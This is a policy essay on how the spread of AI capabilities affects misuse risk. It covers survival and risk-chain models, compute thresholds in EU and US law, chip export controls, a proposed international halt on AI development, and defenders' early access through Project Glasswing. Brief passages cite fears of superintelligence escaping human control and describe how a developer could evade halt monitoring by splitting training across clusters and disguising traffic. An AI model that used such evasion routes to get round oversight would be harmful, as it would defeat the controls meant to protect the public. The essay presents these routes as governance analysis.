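### Biotechnology and the survival of civilisations

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) applies the formula over many years to suggest why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. If *E* people or groups can each end a civilisation, and each does so with probability *P* a year, its chance of surviving *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*). Half of such civilisations end within about 0.7 ÷ (*E* × *P*) years.

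To estimate *E*, Sotos searched a medical research database for articles on genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015. The articles had about 1.56 million authors, 180,000 of whom had written at least five. He treats these people as able to use a dangerous technique if someone discovered one, but accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms today. For nuclear weapons, he puts *E* at about 2, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia.

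If new discoveries raised *E* to 10,000 and *P* were one in ten million, the median survival time would be about 700 years. If all 180,000 frequent authors counted, it would be 39 years. These figures assume that *E* stays constant. When *E* grows at a rate *r*, Sotos shows that the median becomes

ln(1 + *r* × median with constant *E*) ÷ *r*

He considers *E* growing by a few percent a year, as a population might. But *E* could grow much faster if the minimum falls. If *E* doubled every year from 10,000, the median would drop from 700 years to about nine, by which time about 5 million people would have the capability. This example is only illustrative, because nobody has measured how fast *E* is growing, and such growth would eventually have to slow.

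The weak point is *P*, for which Sotos has no data. If the true value is a hundredth of his guess and *E* is constant, the median is a hundred times longer.

### Which actors to fear

Sotos gives every group the same chance of causing a catastrophe, but a government laboratory is far more likely to succeed than an amateur. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, account for this by treating a biological attack as a chain of steps, each of which can fail. Their model has a few very powerful actors and a great many weak ones, yet they found that an attack would most likely come from a powerful actor. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

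For example, suppose a state succeeds at each step of an attack 90% of the time and an amateur 30% of the time. The state is then 3¹⁰ ≈ 59,000 times as likely as the amateur to complete a ten-step attack. If there are 10,000 amateurs for each state, and each is as likely to try as the state, the state is about six times as likely as all the amateurs together to be the source of an attack. If the attack takes five steps, the state is only 3⁵ = 243 times as likely as one amateur to succeed, and the amateurs together are about 41 times as likely as the state to be the source.

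Montague (2023) summarises Sandberg and Nelson as arguing that amateurs and graduate students, taken together, are the main danger. In their model, this is true only when few steps remain. Montague also reports their warning that one especially hard step could overturn the conclusion. In the five-step example, if amateurs succeed at one step only once in a thousand attempts, the state again becomes the more likely source, by about seven to one.

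This model may be the most useful of the models for AI because it separates hacking, where an agent can carry out almost every step of an attack on undefended targets, from biology, where hard laboratory steps remain.

### Shared tools and motives

Groups that download the same model or follow the same published method are not independent. Suppose a million groups rely on one model, and there is an even chance that its plan for an attack works. If it works, each group has a two-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe that year, and if it doesn't, none of them can. Each group's average chance is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 43%, compared with 63% if the groups were independent. Dependence lowers the risk here, but attacks would also tend to happen around the same time, when hospitals or security teams could least cope. Groups also imitate each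 other. Bostrom expects a first nuclear attack of this kind to give other people the idea.

Few people who could do great harm want to, but the number of capable groups and their motives may not be independent. Someone who learns a technique to carry out an attack has a *p* close to 1, and Sotos points out that one such person makes the number of other capable groups irrelevant. Scientists who learn it for their work probably have a far lower *p*, and usually have colleagues who might notice something wrong. As a capability becomes cheaper, it reaches more people outside scientific institutions, so the average *p* could rise along with *N*.

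Bioterrorism has been very rare. This could be because technology has been the main obstacle, or because hardly anyone wants to carry it out. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for the first explanation and says many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if they could. Past attackers such as Aum Shinrikyo show that the motive exists, but not how common it is. If technology was the obstacle, a fall in the minimum group size is much more dangerous than the historical record suggests.

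### The danger from states

States could still be the greater danger. Ten states that each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe in a year would pose the same 1% risk as 10,000 groups that each had a one-in-a-million chance. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* notes that the Soviet Union developed germs that were more virulent and harder to treat, and that Japan used plague in China during the Second World War. The paper finds no evidence that a state has tried to make a biological weapon that could end humanity, but warns that a state could have reason to try for the sake of deterrence.

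Cassidy Nelson, who co-wrote the risk-chain model, shares this concern. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes an article in which she and Rebecca Hersman, a former American defence official, complain that AI companies concentrate on a lone terrorist with a virus. They think this leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

Bostrom's hypothesis also covers states. One of his examples is a weapon that lets whichever country strikes first escape retaliation, so that even a cautious government might attack out of fear. Reducing the number of capable groups would not help much in that case, because two countries with the weapon would be enough to create the danger.

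### When more investment helps the defender

Cheaper AI also helps defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled what happens when both sides invest more. In their cyberattack model, a program has *V* unknown flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds and fixes *D*. As long as neither number exceeds *V*, the attacker is left on average with

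*A* × (*V* − *D*) ÷ *V* usable flaws

If an attacker and a defender each find 10 of 100 flaws, the attacker can use the 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker can use 25. If each finds 90, the number falls back to 9, and if each finds all 100, it is zero. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They also found it in ground invasions, where a defending army leaves gaps in its line until it is large enough to hold the whole border.

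The pattern depends on the defender being able to cover every point of attack. Defenders probably cannot do this in missile defence, where interceptors miss and can get in each other's way. If one interceptor meets each missile and stops it 90% of the time, an average of one missile gets through in an attack of ten, and ten get through in an attack of a hundred, so growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

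The software model assumes that programmers add no new flaws. In practice, defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers introduce them, and users have to install the fixes. The model also includes only one attacker. If the defender has fixed 90 of 100 flaws, an attacker who finds 10 of the 100 can use only one on average. But 100 such attackers searching independently would together find nearly all of the 10 unfixed flaws. A larger number of capable groups therefore makes a defence much less useful unless it is complete.

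Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens for later work. Sotos doubts that defenders could prepare for every possible biological attack. He cites an estimate that there are about 12 trillion ways to change three letters of an influenza genome. Few of these changes would produce a working and distinct virus, but he thinks a defence against all those that did would be very hard to devise. He adds that a defence has to reach people before an attack spreads, which could mean making and distributing billions of doses. Defences that work against any airborne germ would avoid part of this problem.

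### The danger of keeping the minimum high

Measures that keep capabilities scarce can be dangerous too. To protect against easily made nuclear weapons, Bostrom describes a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software watches for suspicious behaviour, and officers intervene. At $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1% of world output. He acknowledges that intensive policing and stronger global government could have very serious downsides, but leaves them almost entirely out of his paper. In a reply, *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance.

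A milder policy would keep the strongest AI models inside a few companies under government supervision. Those companies and officials would have capabilities that nobody else could match, and might use them to spy on opponents, manipulate markets or hold on to power. Outsiders would also lose tools to defend themselves, as ordinary customers did when American export rules left them with weak encryption.

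The formula gives a rough way to compare the two dangers. If each capable group has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an attack each year, reducing the number of groups from 10,000 to 10 cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.001%. The reduction is worthwhile only if it adds less than about one percentage point to the yearly chance of an equally bad abuse of power. Nobody has a good estimate of that chance, and an abuse of power might be harder to reverse than an attack, because those responsible would control the means of reversing it.

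One partial answer is to divide control inside the organisations that keep the capability. Using a nuclear weapon, for example, takes the cooperation of many people, some of whom might refuse. If AI agents replace those people, this protection weakens, because a smaller group of insiders could then misuse the capability.

### What researchers would have to measure

To use these models for policy, researchers would first have to count the groups that can complete a whole attack, not just those that can run a suitable AI model. Trials with realistic tasks can help them do this. Researchers would also need to know how much damage one successful attack would do, how many groups depend on the same tools, and how quickly defenders can respond.

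The yearly probability *p* is much harder to measure. We can make a rough estimate by assuming that all of Sotos's 180,000 frequent authors had the skill for a biological attack throughout the 25 years since the anthrax letters, and that the letters were the only attack by such a person. That gives one attack in 4.5 million person-years, or about two in ten million per person per year. With only one event, the 95% interval runs from about one in 180 million to one in 800,000. The letters killed five people, so this figure does not estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Records of foiled plots and failed attempts would give researchers more data, though governments keep many of them secret.

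Sotos suggests comparing how long the risk takes to reach 1% with how long a defence would take to develop. If the defence would take longer, work on it should start before the capability spreads. With 10,000 capable people and his guess of one in ten million, the risk reaches 1% in about ten years. Across the interval from the anthrax calculation, reaching 1% could take from ten months to 180 years.

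## Rules that depend on there being few developers

Governments can't watch thousands of small groups as closely as they can watch a few large AI companies. Most AI laws and proposals so far assume that only a few developers can build the most dangerous models. Each of these rules stops working once the smallest group able to build such a model falls below a certain size, which varies widely from rule to rule.

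### Compute thresholds in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or ban applies. It is convenient for regulators because a developer can work out a model's training compute in advance, while nobody can test the model for dangerous abilities until it exists.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold of 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the category of models with systemic risk (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue against the classification (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 52*). If the classification stands, the developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict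 access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They must publish a basic report when they release the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.

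New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same two tests and imposes similar duties. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Neither state's law bans any capability outright.

At the price of compute in DeepSeek-V3's final run, a run at the 10²⁵ threshold would cost about $17 million and one at the 10²⁶ threshold about $170 million. In RAND's scheme, a leading state-backed group has up to $10 million for one operation, so only the most capable states could afford a run that crosses either threshold.

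### How a capability slips under the threshold

The legal threshold stays where it is while the compute needed for a given capability falls. If training becomes *g* times more efficient each year, a capability that first takes 10²⁶ operations will need only 10²⁵ after

ln 10 ÷ ln *g* years

The table uses three published estimates of *g*. The last two columns are for the limits in a proposed international halt, described below.

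| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ | To 10²⁴ | To 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 20 | 9 months | 1.5 years | 3.1 years |
| 60 | 7 months | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

The later columns are less reliable, because some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. But a similar fall has already happened at the European threshold. GPT-4 was above it, while DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, was well below it and did better on most common tests.

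Copying a stronger model, known as distillation, is a quicker way to stay under the threshold. An early New York State Senate draft of the RAISE Act treated any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model. The version signed in December 2025 covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to JD Supra, and the 2026 amendment dropped the clause. Even the signed version would not have covered cheap copies such as s1, which cost about $21 in chip time.

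California's definition of a frontier developer probably also excludes a group that downloads a model and fine-tunes it a little. The state counts compute for later training as well as the original run, but the definition refers to compute the developer itself has used, which for such a group would be far below the limit.

### Catching the first developer

People usually defend thresholds as a way to catch the first developer to reach a capability. California's legislators made this case in their findings for SB 53, which describe a law that tracks the most advanced models and avoids burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The legislators also accepted that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

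This defence is reasonable but limited. If the first developer has to test its model and report the results, the government learns about a dangerous capability before others have it, during what Pilz and colleagues call the critical period. But the warning is useful only if someone acts on it, and the reporting duty will not restrain the groups that develop the capability later.

Governments can also update the thresholds. The European Commission must change its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and hardware, and it can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes every year from January 2027, but the legislature would have to pass them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) drafts a treaty for a worldwide moratorium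 on dangerous AI development. Member states would meet at least once a year to review the threshold, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025).

It is hard to decide whether to lower or raise the threshold. Lowering it would catch developers who later reach an old capability with less compute, but the pressure in Europe has been to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 tens of models were about to cross the threshold and the Commission had still not committed to changing it.

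In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) counted about 30 public models above 10²⁵ operations in April 2025 and two above 10²⁶. They forecast that by the end of 2028 there would be 165 above the lower figure (with a 90% interval of 103 to 306) and 81 above the higher one (45 to 148). Some of these will never be sold in Europe, so the Commission won't have to supervise them all. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026.

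Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. A regulator could manage that number, but a moving threshold stops covering old capabilities even sooner than a fixed one does. Kumar and Manning estimate that training compute grows 4-fold to 5-fold a year. If efficiency also improves 3-fold a year, the lowest of the usual estimates, the ratio of the threshold to the compute needed for a given capability grows 12-fold to 15-fold a year. A capability that at first required the largest training run would fall below the threshold in less than a year.

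No single threshold can track both the leading developers and a fixed level of capability. A regulator that cares about both needs a high compute threshold for the leaders and another test, such as measured ability, for everyone else. The European law allows this by letting the Commission designate models, but 36 people can't test every model that a small group might publish.

### Chip export controls

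Chip controls work one step earlier, by making compute harder to assemble. They depend on there being few suppliers as well as few developers. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. A handful of companies supply the fast memory those chips need and the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. New ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, so this chokepoint should last longer than most.

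Since 2022, American controls have restricted which chips Chinese companies can buy. The controls have probably slowed those companies, but DeepSeek still trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 chips that complied with the rules.

A cluster of 2,048 H100s is expensive and hard to hide. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the cluster would have cost about $64 million. A group that only wants to run a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 can use one machine with eight H100s, worth about $250,000 at the same price. Export controls can't keep every such machine from foreign buyers, and they don't apply to a group in the exporting country.

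Smuggling makes this worse because smuggled chips leave few records. Barnett suggests that governments limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encourage these buyers to rent chips in large data centres instead. The buyers could still do their work, and the hardware would stay where officials can find it.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) also argues for keeping the controls. It argues that new training methods let developers spread their chips out without reducing how many they need, so total compute still matters. It suggests that the controls should also consider networking equipment and memory speed, which affect how useful a chip is for large training runs.

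### Government review before release

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the American government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before their release. Soon afterwards, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a stronger power, telling Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide. It restored them on 1 July.

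One letter to Anthropic removed two of the world's strongest models from public use, about as fast as any control on AI could, because every user depended on computers that the company ran. American customers also lost access, although the rule was about foreigners. A critique in Lawfare argues that American policy wrongly assumes that denying rivals the best models will capture most of the economic gains.

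The same approach would not have worked on GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.ai published that month. The American government has no authority over Z.ai's releases, and nobody could have switched off copies already downloaded. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by SaferAI, a non-profit, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. By August the American framework reportedly still did not cover open models.

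Review still has some value when open models exist. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were stronger than GLM-5.2, and delaying them also delays anyone who wants to distill them. But review can only delay capabilities that the reviewed companies have and others lack. With open models four to seven months behind, a 30-day review takes up roughly a seventh to a quarter of that lead.

### Limits on publishing weights

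Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argue that current rules are not equipped for the risks of open weights. Most were written for companies that keep control of their models. A government that wants to limit open weights has to act before publication, and it can act only on developers it has some power over.

The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 covered the weights of some closed models but exempted published ones, and the Trump administration dropped the rule that May. By 2026 American officials were considering action against Chinese open models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", while Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions, according to Lawfare. Sanctions could stop American companies from hosting a Chinese model, but they would do little about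 an individual who already had the file, much as American export rules did little about people who already had PGP.

There are good arguments against a ban on publishing open models that applies only in the United States. A commentary in Just Security argues that it would not slow China and would push universities, start-ups and foreign governments towards Chinese models. Another Just Security article objects that export controls would force developers to check who their users are, which would defeat the purpose of open access, and would hardly affect misuse within the United States. An article in Tech Policy Press also opposes a ban but argues that open models should go through the same risk review as closed ones.

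That last position seems the most sensible, because publication is the only step nobody can reverse. It would work best while few companies can train a model worth restricting. Most of those companies are now in the United States or China, so the two governments could cover nearly all of them if both wanted to, and the Chinese government has been considering its own limits. Once a group outside their reach can train a dangerous model from scratch, a review by either government will not stop it from publishing.

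The table compares how far each rule reaches. The amounts are for a final training run at DeepSeek-V3's price per operation.

| Rule | Smallest group it reaches | Foreign developers | Weights already published |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | One that spends about $17 million, unless the Commission designates a smaller model | Yes, if they offer the model in the EU | Can restrict sales, but not private copies |
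| California and New York thresholds | One that spends about $170 million, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | In principle, if they operate in the state | No |
| Chip export controls | One that needs hundreds or thousands of restricted chips | Yes | Limit only large-scale use |
| American review before release | Any company that depends on the American government's approval | No | No |
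| National ban on publishing weights | Any developer in the country | No | No |

### A proposed international halt

The most ambitious proposal for keeping the number of capable developers small comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the development of more capable general-purpose AI. They mainly fear that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would escape human control and cause human extinction, but they note that a halt would also reduce misuse.

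The agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs need neither. DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as much compute as the upper limit allows. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low as a precaution, because nobody knows how much compute a catastrophically dangerous model would take. The agreement would let people keep using existing models.

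To enforce these limits, governments would locate the world's AI chips and move any cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into monitored facilities. Inspectors would have physical access at first. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips might show whether a chip was training a new model or running an existing one.

The 16-chip limit fits the thresholds fairly well. An H100 working at half its top speed performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so 16 of them together perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶. They would take

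10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 62 million seconds, or two years

to reach the banned level. They would pass 10²² operations in about a week, so a small secret group could easily do a run that was supposed to have approval. It would have much more trouble doing one that was banned outright.

That protection wears off if training methods keep improving. Using the 3-fold yearly estimate, Scher and colleagues point out that the smallest cluster inspectors have to monitor would also shrink 3-fold each year. The limit would fall from 16 chips to less than one in about two and a half years. At 20-fold a year, Scher's later estimate, it would take 11 months. Governments would then have to monitor home computers, which may be impossible and which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable.

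They therefore want to restrict research as well. The ban would cover work on more capable general-purpose AI and on methods that would undermine the monitoring, but not narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that approved training runs used only known methods.

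This is the most intrusive part of the plan, but the rest makes little sense without it. Sudden advances are a danger as well as average progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed about 7-fold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another invention like that could suddenly make the thresholds too high, possibly without anyone outside the laboratory knowing.

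### What would defeat a halt

Barnett, who also helped write the MIRI proposal, examines how governments could lose the option of restraint before they decide to use it. The paper's most important distinction is between training a model and using it. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, enough for inspectors to find, but the finished model can run on only a few. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor far more hardware, including clusters the halt was supposed to leave alone.

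Even if a developer deleted a model, Barnett says that nobody yet knows how to prove to a suspicious rival that every copy is gone. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Developers also save many copies during training, on many different chips.

So a halt has to come before the dangerous model exists, but there is no agreed test for when a model is about to become that dangerous. Barnett counts models that can automate AI research as dangerous in themselves, since they could find more efficient methods without a large training run and make limits on human researchers much less effective. AI agents already do some of this research, which makes a halt harder to design now than when Scher and colleagues published their plan.

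Distributed training threatens the monitoring of chips. Kryś and colleagues call training distributed when a single organisation trains one model across several sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, and decentralised when many people contribute their own chips with nobody in charge. In both cases, each site trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the sites periodically combine what their copies have learned. Newer methods reduce the communication needed between sites, often by as much as a factor of 500, so an ordinary internet connection can be enough.

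Start-ups have already trained models of about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents. The sites training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. These models did worse than others of their size, and it isn't clear how much of that is due to the method. But a developer could use the method to hide a large training run by splitting it between several cloud companies, so that none of them sees enough computing to become suspicious.

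Under the MIRI limits, eight separate clusters of 16 H100s could together exceed 10²⁴ operations in three months, if the slow connections between them did not reduce their performance. The chips would cost about $4 million, which a leading state-backed group in RAND's scheme could afford but a crime syndicate could not. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the 16-chip limit or having internet providers look for the traffic between clusters. Kryś and colleagues warn that a developer could disguise this traffic by synchronising the clusters at irregular times.

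Other threats have more to do with governments than with small groups. A country that expects a ban might stockpile chips first, or refuse to let inspectors into military sites. Companies will lobby against restraint, and the public may come to depend on AI and oppose restraint too. Barnett thinks some of these problems can be reversed, such as a refusal to allow inspections, but that it is almost impossible to undo progress in algorithms or the creation of a dangerous model.

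### The costs of a halt

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI, hurt the industry and financial markets, end the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and that governments now lack the political will to sign it. A country that stopped alone would gain little. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

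An agreement would need strong inspection provisions, and the Biological Weapons Convention had none. Barnett cites the START treaties as a more encouraging precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But missiles are easier to count than lines of research, and a researcher can have a forbidden idea without any equipment.

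The strongest objection is that the halt would give governments dangerous powers. They would track chips, monitor computing and question scientists about their work, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence would leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of it. That reply is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon, because anyone else will compare the halt with today's world and find it much harder to justify. Kryś and colleagues add that spreading AI more widely could prevent a harmful concentration of power.

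Another objection is that society could build defences and adapt, as it has with most dangerous technology. Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks, perhaps biological ones, may be too cheap to carry out and too hard to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have better tools until defenders fix their systems. This seems right about biology and badly maintained computer networks, but it is a reason to spend more on defence whether or not there is a halt.

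The case for the halt depends heavily on the size of the risk. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify their plan, and on that assumption the economic costs look small. If the main danger were misuse by small groups, the case would be weaker, because the halt leaves existing models in use and could at most stop the minimum group size from falling further.

Barnett's immediate recommendations are much cheaper. Governments would track AI chips, keep the chip supply chain narrow, pay for research on monitoring and require developers to report dangerous capabilities. Some of these measures would be useful even to a government that never intends to stop AI development, since it can't enforce any rule on large training runs without knowing where the chips are. Officials might find other uses for the monitoring once they had it, so governments would have to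 set legal limits on it at the same time.

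## Measures that do not depend on there being few developers

Some measures still work when thousands of groups have a dangerous capability, because they protect the likely victims or deter attackers rather than limiting who can build a model. Once a browser's users have installed the fix for a flaw, nobody can use that flaw against them, however good the attacker's AI model is. But people need time to write and install fixes, so it matters how long a capability stays with the companies that first built it.

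### Time to adapt

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks governments can't keep a dangerous capability scarce for good. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she refers to the period before such a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer" and says governments should use it to prepare.

Toner's argument depends on the difference between following the frontier and restricting a fixed level of ability. Chip export controls can slow companies at the frontier, but not someone with eight chips in a basement. She imagines a nuclear bomb that needs less uranium and less enrichment every year. Inspectors could start by watching a few large plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more intrusive and less effective.

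The buffer is the time between the first clear warning of a capability and the date when almost anyone can get it. A government can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread, for example by encouraging companies to keep new models private for a while, or by paying for tests that give an earlier warning. Toner supports both. She thought the buffer for biology had already begun in 2025, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

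### Avoiding, defending and remedying

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a framework for deciding how to use the time. It divides the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Most AI policy addresses the first two stages, while adaptation addresses the other three through avoidance, defence and remedy.

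In one example, a criminal uses a model to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to secret files. The company can make its staff's contact details harder to find (avoidance). It can train staff to recognise such emails and limit who may open the files (defence). It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so that whoever buys the stolen files can't rely on them (remedy).

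The expected damage from misuse is roughly

number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

If avoidance, defence and remedy each halved one of these factors, expected damage would fall to an eighth, even if just as many groups could attack. The formula also shows why a weak defence can still be worth having.

Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples to help with brainstorming and do not claim that any particular measure works. They also warn that societies can be slow to act on what they know. For example, governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

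### Early access for defenders

The first large test of this approach was in hacking. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and other organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. The organisations were to use it to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model.

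By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Human reviewers had time to check 1,752 of them and confirmed that 1,094 were both real and serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, but that average covers only flaws already patched, so the rest will probably take longer. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

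| Date in 2026 | Event or count | Open-source flaws patched |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Glasswing begins | |
| 22 May | 23,019 possible flaws found | 75 of about 530 serious flaws reported |
| About 28 August | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights | |
| 8 September | 26,153 possible flaws | 202 marked "fixed" |
| 2 November | 37,966 possible flaws, 5,087 reported | 217 marked "fixed", 629 patched in all |

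The November figures have led to an argument. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, compared the 217 fixes with the 37,966 findings and called the result a staggering failure. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) checked VulnCheck's numbers against Anthropic's dashboard and found that maintainers had published fixes for 629 flaws, including some they had fixed without answering the report. Most of the 37,966 findings are candidates that nobody has checked. Of the 6,376 that outside experts had reviewed, 6,009 were valid, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

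A fairer measure is the share of reported flaws that maintainers have patched, which is 629 of 5,087, or 12%. Even that is slightly unfair to maintainers, because Anthropic sent many of the reports in the autumn, so they have had little time to patch them. The figures also leave out any flaws that Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products.

### Five months against the backlog

Defenders had about 143 days between the start of Glasswing and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In one comparison, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *GLM-5.3*, a post on the hosting company Donweb's Spanish-language blog.

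Other tests suggest that GLM-5.3 had only partly caught up. The security company Irregular found that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, but it was behind those of the leading closed models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

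Maintainers had published at most 629 known patches for Anthropic's open-source findings when the weights came out, since the count was no higher two months later. Five months was therefore far too short for volunteers to work through the model's findings, though it was long enough for Mozilla, which has paid staff and fixes its own code. Other organisations that could fix their own software also moved quickly. Companies using Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial scanning tool, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

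Unpatched flaws don't always lead to attacks. VulnCheck counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had used two of them. The Donweb post cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who noted on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. That is somewhat reassuring, but a month is a short time, and investigators may not be able to tell which model an attacker ran on a private machine.

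Some critics doubt that Mythos Preview gave defenders much of a lead. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the claim that the model finds flaws better than other models and complains that Anthropic withholds the details. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), the security company Aisle said in June that its own system had outperformed Mythos in several tests. If so, skilled attackers may also have been able to find many of the same flaws, and the buffer was shorter than 143 days, at least for finding them, though building a working attack from a flaw is a separate skill.

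Early access also leaves out most defenders. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe points out that attackers could run GLM-5.2 in private while most security teams were not allowed to use Mythos. A small hospital that is not a partner benefits only when it installs patches others have written.

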